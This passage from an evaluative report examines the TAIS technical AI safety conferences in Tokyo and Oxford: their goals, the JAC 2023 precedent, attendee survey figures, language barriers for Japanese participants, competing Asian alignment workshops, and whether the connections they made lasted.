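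The rest of the programme makes that reading less persuasive. Nobody from Noeon Research gave any of the eight Oxford talks, and the panel took up only 45 minutes of a full day. Two of the panellists, Victoria Krakovna and Fazl Barez, had just given their own talks and had no evident reason to promote the company. Outsiders ran both workshops in 2025, and none of the nine speakers the organisers named when they looked back on TAIS 2024 worked for Noeon Research. If the company wanted to advertise its technology at the conference, it gave itself very little time to do so. Its main benefit was probably the association with well-known researchers, which required giving most of the programme to other people.

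## Why hold the conference in Japan, and did it do what the organisers wanted?

The organisers of TAIS 2024 wanted to show Japanese researchers how people do technical AI safety research, and to show foreign researchers work from Japan that they tended to miss. Their own survey suggests that most attendees were glad they came. The survey is much weaker evidence that the conference reached Japanese researchers, because only about a fifth of attendees were native Japanese speakers. There is little independent evidence of later effects.

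### Japan in 2023

Japan had many AI researchers and an active debate about AI policy, but few people working on alignment. Koichi Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, traced the policy debate to academic meetings in 2015, which were followed by draft government guidelines in 2017. Takahashi, who chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), said the debate had mainly been about immediate risks such as bias, privacy and fake news. Japan had paid relatively little attention to what more capable systems might do. According to the Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details*, safety researchers in Japan and the West had mostly worked separately.

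That conference, JAC 2023, was the main precedent for TAIS. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, held it in central Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023 with Araya, whose staff later spoke at both Tokyo editions of TAIS. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for the effective altruism movement, gave Conjecture $72,827 for it (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Caleb Parikh, who assessed the application, knew of very little outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and was keen to see more. But Parikh had concerns about Conjecture and suspected that the grant might just free the company's own money for less useful projects, so Parikh rated the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been.

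At best, Conjecture hoped to start a conversation about alignment that would continue without outside help. More realistically, it hoped to find two or three good researchers who wanted to work on the problem. It planned for 30 to 40 people and got 65, of whom 27 were from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that 91% of survey respondents would recommend the event to a friend, and that nearly all those from Japan said they had learned more about alignment. Western participants were less impressed, and one said the conference had been no help at all. Much of the weekend was spent introducing the subject, and there were no small groups for advanced participants. Conjecture concluded that the conference had probably not advanced the research of people who already knew the field.

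Language was another difficulty. Everyone spoke English, but not equally comfortably, and participants complained that the word "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese. Conjecture also thought many Japanese participants assumed that a very intelligent machine would be conscious and would get on with people by default. It quoted a senior researcher at RIKEN, the national research institute, who thought it "obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible". Conjecture traced this view to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, but one weekend is weak evidence for that. Japanese researchers' interests are easier to document. They take machine consciousness seriously as a subject, and the organisers of TAIS gave it half of their 2025 programme.

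A lawyer who was a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo offered another explanation in an online discussion. He had a hunch that arguments based on a very small chance of a very specific disaster would never catch on in Japan, but that people there would readily accept one based on a high chance of social disruption. In the same discussion, someone asked whether Japan was worth the effort, since most progress towards powerful AI was happening in the United States and crossing each cultural gap takes work. One person replied that Japanese academics might be less hostile to alignment than Western ones, and that Americans might listen to strange ideas more readily if they came from abroad. Takahashi's answer was that Japan has many researchers and, as the only G7 country in Asia, has a say in international rules.

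In July 2023 Simon McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley, who were not affiliated with AI Safety Tokyo, ran a session and a workshop on alignment at ALIFE 2023, an artificial life conference in Sapporo. The invited speakers were John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Daniel Polani, from artificial life. According to AI Safety Tokyo's *ALIFE 2023*, the three particularly wanted papers from safety researchers who might not otherwise have considered the conference. The organisers of TAIS 2024 later made the same kind of appeal to artificial life researchers. In its funding proposal, AI Safety Tokyo mentioned Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan, who ran an online study group on alignment in Japanese.

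The most lasting result of 2023 was probably ALIGN, which Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, co-founded with Takahashi and others after co-organising JAC 2023. The abstract in OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), the programme of a public forum on AI governance in Yokohama, gives ALIGN's founding year as 2023. Takahashi's slides give September 2024, which must be a mistake because the talk was in June of that year. Conjecture had told its funder that some Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation, and Blaine William Rogers of AI Safety Tokyo wrote that ALIGN was founded in the wake of JAC 2023. Since Kanai was involved in both, JAC 2023 very likely contributed to ALIGN's founding. By June 2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace.

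### Four goals, and a promise to foreigners

Rogers announced TAIS 2024 in November 2023, eight months after JAC. After the conference, the organisers listed four goals:

1. demonstrate technical safety research to Japanese researchers new to the field
2. let established safety researchers share ideas
3. give AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research a good international reputation
4. make TAIS a "Schelling conference" for people in technical safety

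The last term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other. Two people who have to meet in a city but have not agreed where will each go to the place they expect the other to choose. A Schelling conference is the one that researchers attend because they expect everyone else in the field to be there. To become one, a conference needs more than good talks, because people must also be able to predict that it will happen and that others will expect it too.

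The organisers said they had certainly achieved the first three goals and that the fourth remained to be seen.

The list leaves out a benefit the organisers had promised in *Announcing TAIS 2024*, which said that holding the conference in Tokyo would give visitors access to Japanese specialists in singular learning theory, collective behaviour, artificial life and consciousness, "who are often overlooked outside of Japan". This was a good reason to choose Tokyo, since singular learning theory originated in Japan and foreign safety researchers were already building on it. Access to these specialists also gave experienced visitors something to learn, which JAC 2023 had mostly failed to do.

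It is hard to tell how far the organisers kept this promise. Afterwards they named nine of the 19 speakers, of whom only Manuel Baltieri of Araya worked for an organisation based in Japan. They also singled out talks on developmental interpretability by Timaeus, a foreign group using a Japanese theory. But they presumably named the speakers foreign readers would recognise, so the list may not be representative. They published no survey results on whether visitors had discovered Japanese research. The 2025 programme was more balanced, since Kanai led one of its two workshops.

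### What newcomers and speakers got out of it

After TAIS 2024, the organisers received 68 survey responses from in-person attendees. They gave the response rate as 58%, but 68 out of 105 attendees is 65%. A rate of 58% would mean about 117 people, so they may have counted some who signed up but did not come, or made a mistake.

Satisfaction was high in every group, which, as the organisers pointed out, makes it hard to see who benefited more. All the neutral ratings came from the 26 respondents who described themselves as new to AI safety, but this group was also the most likely to be highly satisfied. These newcomers had no more trouble understanding the talks than people who worked for safety organisations or had published safety research. The talks may have been accessible, but experts may also have found talks outside their own field difficult, since topics ranged from neural networks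 to artificial life.

The first goal, though, was about Japanese researchers new to the field, and the organisers published the results for newcomers and for Japanese speakers separately. If 20% of respondents were native Japanese speakers, there were about 14 of them. Even if all 14 were newcomers, 12 of the 26 newcomers were not native speakers, and the true number was probably higher. The survey supports the claim that TAIS 2024 worked for newcomers, but it does not show that the conference worked for Japanese newcomers in particular, so "certainly" is too strong.

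With the feedback from JAC 2023 in mind, the organisers wanted even the most experienced speakers to gain something. Fifteen of the 19 speakers answered the survey. All of them said they had learned something new, and 13 said that taking part was worth both the preparation and whatever else they would have done with the time. The organisers noted that speakers who regretted coming might not answer the survey, but calculated that at least 70% were satisfied even if all four who did not reply were unhappy. The correct figure is 68% (13 of 19). The organisers had expected the more prestigious speakers to get less from the conference, but found no such trend.

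This looks like a real improvement on JAC 2023, but its size is unknown because the two surveys asked different audiences different questions. TAIS 2024 had a programme of research talks, while JAC 2023 spent much of its time on introductions.

The organisers were most disappointed by how few people found new collaborators. In the survey, 45% of respondents, or about 31 people, said they had met a new research collaborator. If nobody who ignored the survey had met one, the share of all attendees would be 29%. Speakers were slightly more likely than others to report a new collaborator, and newcomers were about as likely as experts, but people with a high h-index were much less likely. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times.) Perhaps well-known researchers already have as many collaborators as they can manage.

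The new collaborators counted in the survey were people respondents hoped to work with. The organisers accepted that it was too early to say whether any useful research would result, and they have not published a follow-up. A satisfaction survey taken soon after the event can't settle this, because it records only what people felt and expected. It also had no comparison group to show whether attendees would have met the same people or learned the same things elsewhere. How much someone enjoyed the two days in Odaiba may not predict whether they later work on alignment.

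The survey was more useful as advice on what to change. When asked what they wanted more of, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% chose unstructured networking and 30% chose lectures. One person said the conversations had been by far the most useful part. Participants at JAC 2023 had also rated networking highest. In 2025 the organisers replaced the lectures with two long workshops, which fits these answers, though they did not say the answers were the reason.

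### Language and the missing Japanese audience

The talks were in English, without interpretation because of the cost, and the organisers worried about leaving Japanese attendees behind. In their survey, about 80% of attendees said they spoke technical English. Those with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else. The organisers thought networking had made up for the difficulty of the talks, since about 45% of attendees spoke at least conversational Japanese.

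That explanation is plausible, but the survey reached only people who had decided to come to a conference in English, so it missed anyone put off by the language. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals, and only 20% were native speakers of Japanese. If that share held for all 105 people in the room, about 21 were native speakers. JAC 2023 was less than half the size in person and had 27 participants from Japan, though some may have been foreigners living there.

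The organisers offered two explanations. Some Japanese speakers may have stayed away because they would not have enjoyed a conference in English. Or AI safety may be so much more popular in the West that more migrants than Japanese nationals are interested in it, even though migrants make up only about 2% of Japan's population. ALIGN's experience gives some support to the first explanation. Its online workspace, where people mainly write in Japanese, attracted about 100 active members, so there was some interest among people who could take part in their own language.

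How participants were recruited may also have mattered. Araya personally invited the Japanese participants to JAC 2023, whereas anyone could sign up for TAIS. The TAIS organisers contacted many Japanese universities and media outlets directly and advertised in both Japanese and English, but the translation was not always good. In the Japanese version of its TAIS 2024 notice, AI Safety Tokyo rendered "singular learning theory" as something like "solo learning theory", and "emergent behaviour" as "emergency behaviour". A Japanese specialist in either subject might have wondered whether the organisers knew the field.

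AI translation was becoming available as a cheaper alternative to interpreters. For the Yokohama forum in June 2024, less than three months after TAIS, the forum's organisers planned to have speakers talk in English with automatic AI translation into Japanese, according to OIST. The TAIS organisers promised to work hard to attract Japanese attendees to the next conference. They have published no survey or language figures for 2025, so it is unclear whether they succeeded.

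### Reputation, and a meeting for the whole field

The survey did not measure the organisers' reputation, but at least some of the people they wanted to impress thought TAIS was worth supporting again. MATS went on to sponsor the Oxford edition, and Fazl Barez, a prizewinner in 2024, returned to speak there. Ryan Kidd of MATS also told a later ALIGN audience that he "had a fantastic time" at the conference, though this means little on its own because speakers usually compliment their hosts' country.

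There is less sign that TAIS became a Schelling conference. Most survey respondents said they would attend in 2025, but several added conditions. One named jet lag as the main obstacle, and another would have needed funding. The organisers speculated that almost everyone would come to another TAIS if it was convenient enough. People go to a Schelling conference even when it is inconvenient, so this is a much weaker commitment.

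TAIS also had competition in Asia. TAIS 2025 had only 120 seats, while the Singapore workshop that followed it had over 150 researchers and more than 40 presentations, according to FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). That workshop took place the day before ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so many researchers had another reason to be in the city. In July 2026, nearly 200 people attended a similar event in South Korea, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A researcher who could make only one trip to Asia for a safety meeting had no obvious reason to expect everyone else to choose Tokyo.

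### Did the connections last?

In an update after TAIS 2025, AI Safety Tokyo said the two Tokyo conferences had connected new safety researchers in Japan with established ones in the West. It listed the Japan AI Safety Institute (a government body set up in 2024), RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and several universities on the Japanese side, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge, among others, on the Western side. It also said that its members had attended several events with the AI Safety Institute and were now in contact with "key decision makers and regulators". Rogers considered this especially important because he saw Japan as otherwise very keen to speed up AI development.

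The lists make it likely that people from these places attended, but AI Safety Tokyo gave no examples of "connecting", which could mean anything from being in the same room to writing a paper together. No joint paper appears to credit a meeting at TAIS, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because researchers seldom record where they met their co-authors.

Kidd's ALIGN talk is the best independent example of a continuing link. Ryuichi Maruyama, ALIGN's acting chief operating officer, invited him to speak about building up the field of AI safety, and Kidd began by recalling the Tokyo conference and the people he had met there. Dan Hendrycks, another TAIS 2024 speaker, was on ALIGN's list of members by that June, apparently as an external adviser. Takahashi did not say when Hendrycks joined, so the connection may be older than the conference. ALIGN was a collaborator on TAIS 2024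 and might have found both men without the conference. Still, the organisers hoped for links like these, in which a Japanese group keeps in touch with a foreign researcher who came to Tokyo.

The organisers moved the third edition to Oxford and have not publicly said why. As in 2025, TAIS invited "domestic and international researchers" and hoped to welcome back everyone who had come before. None of the eight speakers was listed with a Japanese institution. People in Japan could follow most of the programme online, but the talks ran from 6.30 pm to 1.45 am Japan time.
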